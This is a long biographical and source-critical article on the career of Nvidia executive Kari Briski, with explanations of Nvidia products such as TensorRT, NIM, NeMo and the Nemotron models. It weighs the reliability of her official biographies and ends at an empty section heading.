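# Kari Briski: career path to Nvidia vice president for generative AI software

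## What the official biographies say

Kari Briski, also known publicly as Kari Ann Briski, is vice president of generative AI software for enterprise at Nvidia, the American company whose chips are the usual hardware for AI. Generative AI produces new material, such as text, computer code or images. Briski works on software that businesses and other large organisations use to build and run their own AI systems. She trained as a computer engineer, worked at IBM and joined Nvidia in 2016.

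Nearly all of that summary comes from one short biography that Nvidia publishes. Interviews, conference programmes and product announcements give more detail about particular years, but most accounts of Briski start with the biography, so it matters how far readers can rely on it.

### Nvidia's chips and the software on them

Nvidia was founded in 1993 and became known for the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that does many calculations in parallel. An ordinary processor has a modest number of powerful cores, while a large GPU has thousands of simpler ones. This design suits video games because the chip can mostly work out the colour of each point on the screen without waiting for the points around it.

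Deep learning, which builds software by training a neural network with many layers on large amounts of data, turned out to need the same sort of arithmetic. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable values called parameters or weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this over an enormous number of examples. During inference, which comes after training, the parameters stay fixed and the model computes an answer from a question or picture that a user puts in. Training and inference both consist largely of independent multiplications, so a GPU can do many of them at the same time.

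A developer pays to train each version of a model once, but pays for inference every time somebody uses it. Nvidia (2026) says in its annual report that inference is the dominant workload, ahead of training, and much of the company's software is meant to make inference faster or cheaper.

Nvidia had revenue of $216 billion in its fiscal year 2026, which ended in January, and $194 billion of that came from data centers, the buildings full of servers where most AI runs. For the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, about double that of a year earlier, with $89.0 billion from data centers.

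Those are mainly hardware sales, but Nvidia also makes software. More than half of its engineers work on software, according to *Business*, the part of its annual filing to American regulators that describes the company. The base layer is CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2006 and which lets programmers use a GPU for work other than graphics. Hundreds of specialised libraries are built on top of it. Much of this software comes with the chips, but Nvidia also sells licences to a suite called NVIDIA AI Enterprise. The suite includes NIM (Nvidia Inference Microservices), which packages models with the software needed to run them as a service, and NeMo, a set of tools for preparing data for generative models and for customising, evaluating and guarding them.

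It is hard to tell from outside Nvidia how much money Briski's software products earn, because the company reports its results in two segments and includes its AI software in the same one as its data-center hardware.

### Strategy, roadmaps and requirements

According to Nvidia's biography, Briski oversees "strategy, roadmaps and requirements for AI software and services". This is a fairly exact description of product management, the work of deciding what a product should do, for whom and in what order. The examples below use NIM to illustrate each of the three terms, but they are not a record of decisions she made.

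Strategy means choosing the customers, the problem to solve for them, and how the product will make money. A company could aim a packaged model at firms that employ their own AI engineers or at firms that have none, and the two would want quite different things from it. The company also has to decide whether to charge for the package. Nvidia is in an unusual position for a software maker, since a free product can still pay for itself if it leads people to buy or rent more GPUs. Nvidia writes in its annual report that open models, whose weights anybody can download and adapt, "activate demand across the entire stack".

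A roadmap sets the order and dates of the work, such as which models to package this quarter, which kinds of GPU to support, and which customer requests to postpone. At a company that also sells chips, the hardware release schedule presumably strongly influences the roadmap, because a new GPU is not much use to buyers without working software.

Requirements are the most concrete of the three. A requirement is precise enough for an engineer to build to and a tester to check. For example, it might be that a packaged model must run on a single GPU of a certain type and begin its answer within half a second, rather than just that the model must be fast.

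Engineers then write the code, and researchers design and train the models. A product manager may have been an engineer, and may often debate with engineers what is feasible, but does a different job. When Briski's name is on the announcement of an Nvidia model, her title is therefore good evidence that she helped decide what the product was for and who would want it, but not that she designed the network. The word "oversees" suggests that she is further removed from the daily work, since a vice president would normally direct the people who do the day-to-day product management.

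### One text on many pages

The three-sentence biography appears on Nvidia's *Kari Briski*, the author page for her articles on the company's blog. According to a copy from May 2026, Briski is vice president of generative AI software for enterprise, with the duties described above. She has worked in software development for over 25 years and has been a leader in technology product management for 20. She joined Nvidia in 2016, having previously worked at IBM, and has a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Pittsburgh. Below the biography are links to nine articles, on subjects such as Nvidia's Nemotron family of open models and NIM services that act as guardrails (software that checks a model's inputs and outputs).

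Nvidia is about the best possible authority on Briski's title, because it gave her the title, and it must have a record of the year it hired her. Its statements about IBM and Pittsburgh are presumably secondhand, based on what Briski told the company, though there is no particular reason to doubt them.

Many other pages agree with Nvidia's biography. Cohesity's *Kari Briski*, a speaker page from a data-security company's conference site, has Nvidia's three sentences word for word. VentureBeat's *Kari Briski* (2024), from the technology news outlet's Transform conference, has an earlier version with an older job title, "AI models, software and services", and lower numbers of years. MIT Technology Review's *Kari Ann Briski* matches VentureBeat's text except that it calls her "Kari" in places and uses a few more commas. Masters of Scale's *Kari Ann Briski*, a guest page from a podcast producer,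 also has the earlier version.

The four organisations' pages do not independently confirm the biography on Nvidia's own page. Conference organisers ordinarily print whatever biography the speaker or the speaker's employer sends them, and the closeness of the wording makes another explanation unlikely. If Nvidia had the year 2016 wrong, all four pages would too.

The copies can help with dates. VentureBeat's page is for a 2024 event, and MIT Technology Review's was online by 18 October 2024, so the older title was in circulation then.

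Masters of Scale's *Inside Nvidia's full-stack approach to AI (with Nvidia's Kari Ann Briski)* rewords Nvidia's biography as bullet points, with the same counts of years and the same degree, so it is not an independent source. It also makes two claims that Nvidia's text lacks. It credits Briski with helping to shape Nvidia's work on generative AI, inference microservices and "sovereign AI" (AI that a country builds with its own computers, data and workforce), and with building partnerships with companies including AWS, Meta and IBM. It gives no dates for either claim and names no specific agreements, so the claims are better read as a publicist's outline of her work than as events in her career.

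### Why the years of experience date nothing

The earlier version of the biography makes the two counts of years unreliable for reconstructing a chronology. Otherwise, subtracting 25 from the date on the page would give the year her career began.

The 2024 text in VentureBeat credited Briski with over 20 years in software development and 15 as a leader in product management. By 9 May 2025, the Latin American edition of Nvidia's *Kari Briski* listed over 25 years in software development and 20 in product management leadership. Both figures rose by five in about a year, or in under seven months if measured from the October date of the MIT Technology Review page.

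Whoever maintains the text probably uses multiples of five and updates it only occasionally. That would explain why Nvidia's page still gave 25 and 20 a year later, in May 2026, when exact counts would each have risen by one.

For software development, the two versions are at least compatible, since someone with 24 years of experience can truthfully claim "over 20" and, not long afterwards, "over 25". If the later figure is right, Briski began before May 2000, though how long before is unknown.

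The figures for product management are less consistent. Fifteen years in 2024 puts her first leading role in about 2009, but 20 years in 2025 puts it in about 2005, so the figures cannot both be exact. They are compatible if the word "over" applies to both figures in the sentence, which is how Masters of Scale read it when it wrote "15+ years". In that case, they establish only that she started before the middle of 2005, in a post the biography does not name.

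The two counts don't establish how long she wrote software before she moved into product leadership. They differ by five in both versions, but if the writer rounded each figure down to a multiple of five, the true interval could be anywhere from a few months to nearly ten years.

Old versions also stay online. In July 2026, the Masters of Scale page still had the lower counts and the older title, more than a year after Nvidia had replaced both. The page has no date, so a reader who saw only that version would mistake the older title for Briski's current job.

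### What Nvidia leaves out

The biography implies that Briski worked for more than fifteen years before joining Nvidia. It describes that period only as "working at IBM", without a job title, product or starting date, and the wording does not rule out other employers. Other sources give details of her IBM posts. For example, *Kari Ann Briski*, an entry in The Org's career database, lists roles there in both engineering management and product management.

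The biography is hardly more detailed about her decade at Nvidia. It gives only her arrival in 2016 and her present title, not the job Nvidia hired her for or the date she became a vice president. It also omits how many people work for her, and her title is little help in judging the scale of her job, since large American technology companies have many vice presidents whose departments differ greatly in size.

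The biography also does not name the person Briski reports to. In December 2024, she was not on Nvidia's executive biographies page, which listed six people: the founders, Jensen Huang and Chris Malachowsky, and four company officers, all executive vice presidents, in charge of finance, legal affairs, operations, and sales and field operations. Her absence is weak evidence about her influence over products, because none of the four officers had a job devoted to software.

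Nvidia's structure makes her place in it even harder to infer. IANS's *Nvidia interim CEO Kress vows to continue role in 'powering AI revolution'* (2026), a news agency report, put the number of department leaders reporting directly to Huang at about 60. With that many, a vice president for enterprise AI software could plausibly have reported to him or worked a level below. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive on 12 November 2026 after Nvidia announced Huang's resignation, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November.

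## Education, IBM and the first years at Nvidia

Briski chose computer engineering by the end of her first year at university. It was then a new degree that combined electrical engineering with computer science, she said in early 2025 on entrepreneur Rana el Kaliouby's podcast Pioneers of AI. Training in both hardware and software suits someone who later has to decide what software a chip company should make.

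Briski was the only girl in her high school drafting classes and one of five women who graduated in computer engineering in 2000. She mentioned the five women in her class again on a podcast run by the data company Cloudera, which published highlights of the interview as *The Art of Getting Stuff Done with NVIDIA's Kari Briski*. The episode came out on 22 January 2025 (The AI Forecast, *Women Leaders in Technology*, 2025). Both statements are Briski's own, so they count as one source for the number and the year. She didn't name the university on Pioneers of AI, but Nvidia's biography lists it as Pittsburgh.

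The year 2000 is consistent with a conference biography from October 2019, which credits her with almost 20 years in the industry. It is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's later count of "over 25 years" in software development, which implies a start before May 2000. Either the company rounded up by a few weeks or it counted work she did as a student.

Briski may have done paid engineering work as a student. The Org, a career database, lists two posts as a "cooperative engineer", at US Airways Engineering and at Adelphia Business Solutions, a telecommunications company. Students in cooperative programmes alternate terms of study with terms of paid work. US Airways had a large hub at Pittsburgh in those years, which makes a placement there plausible, but neither company's records are available to confirm it.

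A second database entry, me.sh's *Kari Briski*, lists degrees in computer engineering, electrical engineering, software engineering and computer science. Nvidia lists only one bachelor's degree, so the entry most likely splits a combined subject into its parts. Both databases also mention study at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, which me.sh describes as distance education, but neither lists a qualification from there.

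### The posts at IBM

The IBM years are the least well documented part of Briski's career. The Org lists four job titles, without dates: senior engineering development manager, senior development manager in Business Analytics, senior product manager for z Systems software, and program director for z Systems software. The me.sh entry has a similar list and adds technical sales and advisory engineering. If the order is right, she managed engineers first and later moved into product management on a different line of products.

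IBM used the name Business Analytics for software that companies use to analyze their own data. At a London customer event, IBM (2013) held sessions on three such products: Cognos, which produces reports and charts from a company's databases; SPSS, which does statistics and prediction; and TM1, which handles budgets and financial planning. A development manager in that division would have run a team of programmers working on one or more products like these. Neither database lists the product.

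The z Systems were IBM's mainframes, large computers that banks, airlines and governments use to process huge numbers of transactions without interruption. Their software is a business of its own, and IDUG's *Skyla Loomis* (2025), an IBM executive's biography on a user group's conference site, lists its core products. CICS and IMS run transactions such as cash withdrawals, Db2 stores the records, and z/TPF handles extremely high transaction volumes, such as those of airline reservation systems. IBM also sells tools for writing, securing and managing mainframe programs. This describes the business in 2025, and the databases do not record which part of it Briski worked on.

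Briski's IBM job titles include the product name "z Systems". IBM wrote "System z" in its 2013 material, "z Systems" in 2016 and "IBM Z" by 2025, so the titles would fit her last years there before she left for Nvidia. This is weak evidence, since people often describe an old job using the product's name at the time they updated their profile.

IBM's *zManage at Edge2016* (2016), a conference brochure, confirms that the company's z Systems software group used the job title "program director". The staff it lists include a vice president, two directors and then a program director responsible for a portfolio of service-management products. If the order reflects rank, a program director was a fairly senior manager, one step below a director.

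No IBM paper, talk or announcement has turned up that names Briski in any of these posts. Her employment at IBM is well supported, because Nvidia publishes it and she has let it stand for years. Her job titles there, their order and dates, and the products she worked on remain unconfirmed. The agreement between the two databases adds little evidence, because such sites commonly copy from a person's own online profile. The me.sh text also looks machine-written, because it credits her with "revolutionary software solutions" on the mainframe without naming any.

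On the Cloudera podcast, the interviewer asked Briski what she would tell women who feel stuck in mid-career, and she advised them to make a change. She said she had felt stuck too and "was scared to leave a company or switch a position". She had looked at the people ahead of her, seen little diversity, and asked herself whether she cared enough about the work to break the glass ceiling there.

She named no company or year, so this may not be about her departure from IBM, the only full-time employer before Nvidia that the public record names. The words "or switch a position" could refer to a move within one company, and she may have been combining several decisions into one piece of advice.

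### When Briski joined Nvidia

Nvidia gives 2016 as the year she joined. However, the introduction to AI Business' *Experts in AI* (2018), an interview from a trade conference in San Francisco, was published on 9 October 2018 and refers to "the 18 months since Kari Ann Briski joined NVIDIA", which would mean she joined in about April 2017.

Whoever wrote the introduction probably mistook a figure Briski gave for improving the speed of Nvidia's products, 18 months, for her length of service. She said in the interview that when she started, Nvidia "had just launched our first inference chip, the P4", along with the first version of TensorRT, its software library for making trained neural networks run faster. Since then, she said, the company had improved performance tenfold "in just about 18 months".

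Her recollection about the P4 is more useful, because other documents date the launch. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the P4 and a larger chip, the P40, in Beijing. Nvidia (2016) dated its press release 12 September, and the trade publication HPCwire (2016) reported the announcement at the time. Nvidia's *New Pascal GPUs Accelerate Inference in the Data Center* gave November as the planned release date for the P4.

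TensorRT is slightly harder to date because it began under another name. Nvidia (2016) announced it on 20 June as the GPU Inference Engine (GIE) and at first offered it only to selected developers for evaluation. It renamed the product TensorRT in September, when it launched the P4. If Briski correctly remembered the two products as new when she arrived, and Nvidia has the right year, she started between mid-September and the end of December 2016.

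Two other statements fit this. The October 2019 biography on O'Reilly's speaker page, *Kari Briski* (2019), says she had spent "the last 3 years" at Nvidia, which suggests she started in about October 2016. On Pioneers of AI, el Kaliouby said that Briski had been there for eight years, which suggests a start around the turn of 2016 and 2017. This second statement is weak evidence, because el Kaliouby may have subtracted 2016 from the current year.

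Autumn 2016 is therefore the best estimate. Briski could have arrived in April 2017 and still described a chip that had reached customers five months earlier as "just launched", but then Nvidia would have the year of her hiring wrong, and "3 years" would be two and a half rounded up. Misreading "18 months" would be a much smaller mistake. The 18 months can't be the time since the P4 launch either, because that was 25 months before the interview. Eighteen months from September 2016 runs to March 2018, so Briski may have been quoting performance figures from that spring.

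She was also imprecise about the P4, which was not Nvidia's first chip for inference. *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P40 & Tesla P4* (Smith, 2016) describes the new cards as direct successors to the M40 and M4, and Nvidia had used the M4 to demonstrate GIE in June. The P4 and P40 added special instructions for the low-precision arithmetic that speeds up inference.

### What TensorRT does to a trained network

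A newly trained neural network is accurate but usually slow. The researchers who built it wanted software that was easy to change, and they kept the numbers precise so that training could make very small adjustments. Once the model is in a product, nobody needs to change it, so the calculation can be reorganised to run faster. In a technical article for developers, Nvidia (2016) explained how its library does this, with a build phase that runs once and a deployment phase that lasts as long as the product runs.

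The developer starts by giving TensorRT the network's structure and trained weights, then marks which output the application needs and sets the maximum batch size, which is the largest number of pictures or other inputs the GPU will process together. Larger batches keep the chip busier, but the first user in a batch has to wait for the others.

TensorRT then removes any layer whose output isn't used, and next looks for layers to merge. Image-recognition networks very often run three operations in a row: a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the picture and adds up the products; a bias, which adds a constant; and a ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. If they run separately, each needs its own small program on the GPU, and the chip may have to write the intermediate results to memory and read them back. TensorRT fuses the three into one layer, so the GPU can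 apply the bias and ReLU before it writes the convolution's results to memory. Nvidia calls this vertical fusion.

Some networks send the same data to several layers that perform the same kind of operation with different weights. In horizontal fusion, TensorRT combines these layers into one larger layer, which reads the data once and uses more of the chip. It then splits the result and sends each part where the original network would have sent it.

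To measure the effect, Nvidia compared GIE with Caffe, a common deep learning program of the period. It ran GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, on an M4 GPU, one image at a time, and averaged the times over 1,000 runs. Layers that GIE had fused both vertically and horizontally contributed about 30% of the total speed-up. Most of the rest came from layers with only vertical fusion, which gained less on average but made up the bulk of the computation. The article's headline figure, up to 16 times the performance per watt, compares a GPU running GIE with an ordinary processor, so much of that difference is due to the chip.

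Fusion doesn't change the weights, and the answers should be the same apart from tiny rounding differences. The next step does change the numbers. Networks normally store each weight in 32 or 16 bits, and TensorRT's second version could convert the calculation to 8-bit integers (INT8), which have only 256 possible values. If all the values in a layer lie between −2 and 2, the software can multiply each by 63.5 and round to the nearest whole number, which gives integers from −127 to 127. A value of 0.5 becomes 31.75 and rounds to 32, and dividing by 63.5 gives about 0.504. The error is small, but a network contains millions of such values, and a badly chosen range would make the errors larger.

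In return, INT8 numbers take up a quarter of the space of 32-bit ones, and the P4 could multiply four pairs of them and add up the products in a single instruction. Nvidia rated the chip at about 5.4 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic and 21.8 trillion in INT8, about four times as many. In a general statement about research findings, the company wrote that reduced precision had "minimal impact on accuracy", but customers would still have had to test this on their own networks.

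Finally, TensorRT tunes the network for the GPU model that will run it and saves the result as a file that Nvidia calls a plan. In deployment, a program loads the plan, feeds it batches of data and returns the outputs. The server does not need the original deep learning software.

Nvidia had announced all of this by September 2016, so if Briski joined that autumn, she didn't originate TensorRT. Two years later, her job title covered Nvidia's accelerated computing software and she described TensorRT as one of the company's achievements, but no document from the period names her as its head.

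### The 2018 interview

Briski told AI Business that Nvidia had been "inferencing probably around 600 frames per second" when she started and had reached about 8,000. A frame is one image that the network processes. She called the increase tenfold, presumably rounding, but it is about 13-fold.

The bigger difficulty is that she didn't say which network, GPU or batch size she meant. In a footnote to a September 2016 press release, Nvidia reported that a server with eight P40 GPUs processed 52,000 images a second with GoogLeNet in batches of 128, or 6,500 for each GPU. A starting point of 600 must therefore come from a slower chip, a heavier network, smaller batches or some combination.

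The gain also cannot be credited to software alone. By January 2018, Nvidia was presenting the V100, a newer and much larger GPU, as part of its inference platform, with TensorRT optimising networks for it (Nvidia, 2018). If Briski was comparing a P4 in 2016 with a V100 in 2018, much of the improvement came from new hardware. Her figures are mainly evidence of how Nvidia described its progress.

She compared AI to a 16-year-old about to drive, who can be put on the road but is still young. She said businesses had trouble with it because new kinds of network were appearing so quickly that companies could not keep a system stable. She dismissed one network from about five years earlier as "a toy now", too shallow for real applications. AI Business printed its name as "Alexa", but she almost certainly meant AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Deeper networks were more accurate but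 needed more computing power.

She thought companies lacked tools. Programmers of ordinary software had continuous integration and continuous delivery, automated systems that test each change and put it into service, so they could update a product often without breaking it. Equivalent tools for neural networks were only starting to appear, including ones for pruning, which removes parts of a network that contribute little. She expected more tools within a year or so for finding faults and bottlenecks, for instance by showing whether a slow network was waiting for data or for arithmetic.

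She also gave an example of a latency budget, the time an application has to give the user an answer. A company might want to replace a statistical model in an existing application with a neural network. The network would have to finish in the same short time as the old model, however much more accurate it was. This is a real engineering constraint and also a good argument for buying GPUs and using TensorRT. Briski, whose job was to position such products, offered no survey or customer figures to show how often latency was what held companies back.

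Asked what beginners in AI should do, Briski recommended Nvidia's training programme, the Deep Learning Institute, and said she had taken some courses on Coursera, a website for university-style classes, "when I first started". She didn't say whether she meant at Nvidia or in AI, but if the databases are right about her years working on analytics and mainframes, deep learning may well have been new to her when she joined Nvidia.

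AI Business gave her title as Senior Director for Accelerated Computing and Software Product. Its introduction also implies that Nvidia hired her at that rank, but the same sentence seems to have the date wrong, and nothing else supports the claim. She spoke at the conference in 2017 about the V100 and its software libraries, and few people in the audience raised their hands when she asked who had heard of the chip. She returned in 2018 to give a keynote on taking neural networks from research into cloud services.

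### From senior director to vice president

A year later Briski had almost the same title, Senior Director of Accelerated Computing Software and AI Product. According to O'Reilly, she and two Nvidia colleagues, Neil Truong and Khoa Ho, were scheduled to give a 40-minute session on 30 October 2019 at TensorFlow World, a conference about Google's deep learning software. The session was to cover running TensorFlow on very large groups of GPUs, using as examples the DGX SuperPOD, a cluster Nvidia designed from its own servers, and Summit, a US government supercomputer.

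They planned to discuss several applications, including BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before. By then her work evidently extended beyond TensorRT and inference to software for the largest machines, and covered language as well as images. According to her biography for the event, she worked in Nvidia's "data center and deep learning software group".

After that, the public record of her career has a gap of more than four years. No dated interview, talk or announcement from 2020 to 2023 that names her has turned up, although Nvidia was releasing products close to her field throughout. When the company launched its TensorRT 8 library in July 2021, AIwire's *NVIDIA Launches TensorRT 8 to Make Conversational AI Smarter* (2021) quoted Greg Estes, Nvidia's vice president of developer programs. When it introduced a cloud service for customising large language models under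 the NeMo name in September 2022, VentureBeat's *Nvidia enables broader usage of AI with LLM cloud services* (2022) quoted Paresh Kharya, a senior director of accelerated computing products.

Briski may have been involved with one or both products even though she was not their spokesperson. Companies choose spokespeople for many reasons, and Estes's job was developer relations in general. Kharya's title resembles the one Briski held in 2019, but large product organisations can have several senior directors with similar titles, and there is no sign that Kharya replaced her.

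Briski was a senior director at Nvidia in October 2019 and had become a vice president by 2024, when VentureBeat's conference page listed her as vice president of AI models, software and services. An undated me.sh entry may reflect an intermediate stage. Its headline gives her title as "Vice President of Software Product Management for AI/HPC" (HPC is high-performance computing, or supercomputing), but the text below still lists her as a senior director, apparently because only the headline was updated.

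Briski's different vice president titles may not mark separate promotions. Cloudera introduced her as vice president of AI software product management in January 2025, and at about the same time Pioneers of AI used the title from VentureBeat's page.

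## The present role in generative AI software

Briski's title had changed again by 9 May 2025, when the Latin American edition of Nvidia's blog listed her as vice president of generative AI software for enterprise. The page described her duties in the same words as the biography VentureBeat published in 2024, which suggests that Nvidia had renamed her existing job.

The only apparent promotion is in a report from Nvidia's spring conference. *Nvidia expands open AI model portfolio and enlists partners for frontier development* (2026), published by the technology news site SiliconANGLE on 16 March, gives Briski's title as "senior vice president of generative AI software". Nvidia's own author page still had "vice president" two months later. Biographies can be out of date, so Nvidia's press release for its Washington conference on 1 December 2026 is better evidence. Its Chinese text, which the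 manufacturing news site e-works published as *NVIDIA 开放模型推动企业与行业前沿发展*, gives her title as vice president of open models and software. A separate Chinese report, 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026), has the same title. Neither text uses the standard Chinese term for a senior vice president, so SiliconANGLE was probably mistaken.

"Open models and software" may be Briski's new title, or a short description that suited the announcement. Two days later, the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* (Martindale, 2026) used a photograph of Briski with a description that still included "Generative AI Software for Enterprise".

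### How a company adapts a model

An insurance company might want an AI system to read claims letters, send each one to the right department and draft a reply. A general-purpose model writes well but has no information about the insurer's policies or departments, and the letters contain medical details that the insurer would rather keep on its own computers. The insurer could download an open model and adapt it with Nvidia's software.

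The insurer starts with its data. NeMo Curator, the part of NeMo that prepares text and other material for training, can remove duplicates, filter out poor-quality documents and find personal information. Duplicates matter because a model trained on the same letter hundreds of times tends to memorise it. Developers also use Curator on much larger collections. Nvidia (2026) describes in a customer story how the Korean company Trillion Labs used it while building language models for Korea.

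Next, the insurer trains the model on past letters paired with the correct department and a good reply. This is a form of post-training, the further training of a model that already works. Changing every parameter would take a lot of computing power, so developers often use low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. The developer instead trains two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original. Together, the thin grids contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

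The insurer now uses NeMo's evaluation tools to compare the adapted model with the original on letters it kept out of the training data. It should also run more general tests, because a model can get better at one task and worse at others. If the adapted model keeps sending flood claims to the motor department, the insurer probably needs more examples of flood claims.

NeMo Guardrails then goes between the users and the model. In January 2025, Briski announced three NIM microservices for it, each of which runs a small model that does one check:

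- Content safety checks the user's message and the model's answer for harmful material, such as threats or hate speech.
- Topic control checks whether the conversation is still on subjects the operator has approved, so the insurer's assistant can decline to discuss an election.
- Jailbreak detection checks incoming messages for attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules.

None of these three checks whether a statement about an insurance policy is true, so the insurer would need another safeguard for that. Every check also adds a delay, which is a good reason to use small models for them.

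Finally, the insurer deploys the adapted model as a NIM, and its other programs can send requests to the model through a standard interface. The insurer can run the NIM in its own data center or on rented machines. With NIM, customers also avoid much of the tuning they once did themselves with TensorRT.

A customer that wants more help can use AI Foundry, a service that combines these tools with Nvidia's models, computing power and experts. Briski told Pioneers of AI that customers "bring the data and the model is theirs". She described the same arrangement for countries that want models in their own languages, and gave AI Sweden as an early example.

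The gains from adapting a model can be large, although the published figures come from companies with a commercial interest in them. According to the December 2026 release in e-works, partners including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Salesforce reported up to 60% better accuracy and up to three times faster inference after post-training Nemotron models on their own data. These were the best results, and a typical customer should expect smaller gains.

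### Her articles for Nvidia

Nvidia's author page for Briski lists nine articles from July 2024 to August 2025, which are the best dated record of her responsibilities. The earliest announced Mistral NeMo 12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model that Nvidia built with the French company Mistral AI. Her article on AI Foundry followed within days.

In August 2024, Briski introduced a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of the Mistral model. Nvidia's researchers had pruned the larger network and then used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one's outputs. Six years earlier, she had told AI Business that tools for pruning were only starting to appear. On Pioneers of AI, she described the trade-off as perhaps 90% of the accuracy for three times the throughput (output in a given time). That trade-off suits tasks like sorting letters better than tasks where mistakes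 have serious consequences. Another August article announced NIMs for models suited to Japanese and Taiwanese users.

In January 2025, about ten days before the guardrails, Briski announced two Nemotron families: Llama Nemotron, which Nvidia built on Meta's open Llama models, and Cosmos Nemotron, for images and video. A timeline in *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert for Interconnects, dates the first Nemotron model, which had 8 billion parameters, to November 2023.

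Her remaining three articles focus less on single products. One explains why models improve with more computing power (February 2025), another promotes sovereign AI in Europe (June), and the third describes how companies such as CrowdStrike, Uber and Zoom were using Nemotron (August).

By the summer of 2024, Briski was already speaking publicly for Nvidia about its models, the tools to adapt them and the packages to run them. The articles do not show when she took charge of each product, which may have been much earlier, or that she built any of them. She may not have written every sentence herself, since communications staff often help draft executives' articles.

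### Her account of product management

Asked about her job on Pioneers of AI, Briski said that a product manager has "to know the why". She gave the example of chip features such as reduced precision, like the P4's 8-bit arithmetic, and sparsity, which lets a GPU skip multiplications by zero. A GPU should support such a feature, she said, because somebody needs it to build a particular model, for instance one that produces speech. She also said that Nvidia builds its own models partly to "push the limits of our hardware systems".

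Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning research, made this argument more fully to Interconnects in January 2026. He said Nvidia can't simply ask its customers what the next chip should do, because they spend a lot of money finding out and keep the answers to themselves, so Nvidia has to train large models to find out for itself. He also said that its GPUs had supported sparsity since the Ampere generation, which came out in 2020, but that he didn't think people used it enough, which means the feature's "why" is still incomplete by Briski's test.

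Briski also considered working with partners part of her job. She said a partnership requires each company to offer something the other needs and to commit to the other's success. She did not want firms to join "because I'm NVIDIA". Nvidia also reaches many of its customers through partnerships, since a business may first use Nvidia's models inside another company's product.

She called her product managers "T people", after the shape of the letter, because they need broad knowledge and the ability to go deep into a subject quickly. They constantly deal with engineering architects and must be able to tell them when a plan doesn't make sense.

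All this is Briski's own description of her work as a manager, given to a friendly interviewer, and she gave no example of a product she had cancelled or an argument she had lost. Catanzaro's account supports what she said about models and hardware. The rest is plausible, but no outside source confirms it.

### Who leads Nemotron

Briski is almost certainly one of three vice presidents leading Nvidia's Nemotron effort. Lambert introduced Catanzaro in Interconnects as "one of the 3 VP's leading the effort of 500+ technical staff" but didn't name the other two. While explaining how Nvidia had brought its scattered Nemotron projects together, Catanzaro said he worked very closely with "John Cohen and Kerry Briski", as the transcript spells them. These must be Jonathan Cohen, another Nvidia research leader, and Kari Briski. Catanzaro said they had concluded that Nemotron was "better together,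 all three of us". He introduced their names with "for example", so there may be other leaders, but his count of three matches Lambert's.

Catanzaro and Cohen lead research, while Briski leads product management. According to Catanzaro, Nemotron has about 20 technical areas, each with a "pilot in command" who collects ideas, has people run experiments and records the decision where others can review it. Ideas must then pass an "integration study", in which researchers combine perhaps a hundred changes and check whether the result beats the previous model. Nothing in his account suggests that Briski chooses a network's design or the mix of data used to train it.

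Briski seems to have influenced how the work is organised. Nvidia's groups had been building separate models and datasets, using separate sets of GPUs and hardly acknowledging each other's work in their papers. Catanzaro had thought of barring staff from publishing AI papers unrelated to Nemotron, but decided that this would only cause resentment. Instead, the three leaders agreed to combine their efforts and kept telling their teams so. Catanzaro's account is better evidence of Briski's standing inside Nvidia than any conference biography, because he was a colleague describing a decision and had no particular reason to promote her.

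The figure of 500 is Catanzaro's estimate of the number of people working more or less full-time on Nemotron technologies, including speech recognition, training and inference software, not the size of Briski's department. About 2,000 people were invited to a Nemotron meeting that month.

Part of the work Catanzaro described is close to product management. A new model needs to run fast on all the popular inference programs from the first day, in versions compressed for different machines, and be easy to install. Otherwise people will try something else, however good the model is. He thought Nvidia still had a lot to improve here, and he didn't say which of the three leaders was responsible.

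### From Nemotron 3 to Nemotron 4

Nvidia began the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025 with its smallest model, Nano. According to Interconnects, Nano has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Nano is a mixture of experts, in which a small part of the network routes each token to some of its many sub-networks. This cuts the arithmetic to roughly a tenth, but the computer still needs enough memory for the whole model. Nvidia published the training recipes, code and datasets along with the weights.

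Briski presented the largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, in March 2026. She told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia had pretrained it "completely in NVFP4", a format that stores each number in four bits. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, so each small block of numbers shares a scale factor that adjusts its range. Nvidia developed NVFP4 for its Blackwell chips. Training a large model in it tested the hardware, as Briski had described, and showed customers that the feature worked.

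Briski claimed twice the maximum throughput of the best existing open base model. Nvidia also advertised a fivefold gain in throughput efficiency, apparently against a different baseline, so buyers could not treat the two figures as the same result.

At the same event, Briski announced the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that would share data, expertise and computing power. Its first project was a base model by Nvidia and Mistral AI that Nemotron 4 would be built on. Meanwhile, Nvidia continued with version 3.5, releasing a light model called Lightning in August. In November, it packaged another model, Super VL, with a chemistry dataset and training recipes for scientists.

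On 1 December, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, which is due in early 2027, with Ultra and Lightning versions to follow. The company promises that the model will generate tokens five times faster, but does not say in its summary of the news which model it used for comparison. The numbering is confusing because Nvidia already used the name Nemotron-4 for two unrelated models in 2024.

A smaller model in the same announcement may be more immediately useful to the imaginary insurer. e-works reports that Nemotron 3.5 Decision, due in December 2026, has 8 billion parameters and chooses from a fixed list of options. It can sort a document, pick a tool, or decide that a question needs a larger model or a person. Almost two years earlier, on Pioneers of AI, Briski had described "routers" that send questions to different models. Many companies were working on the idea by then, so her remarks show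 continuity in what she promoted, not that she invented it.

### Model Risk Bench

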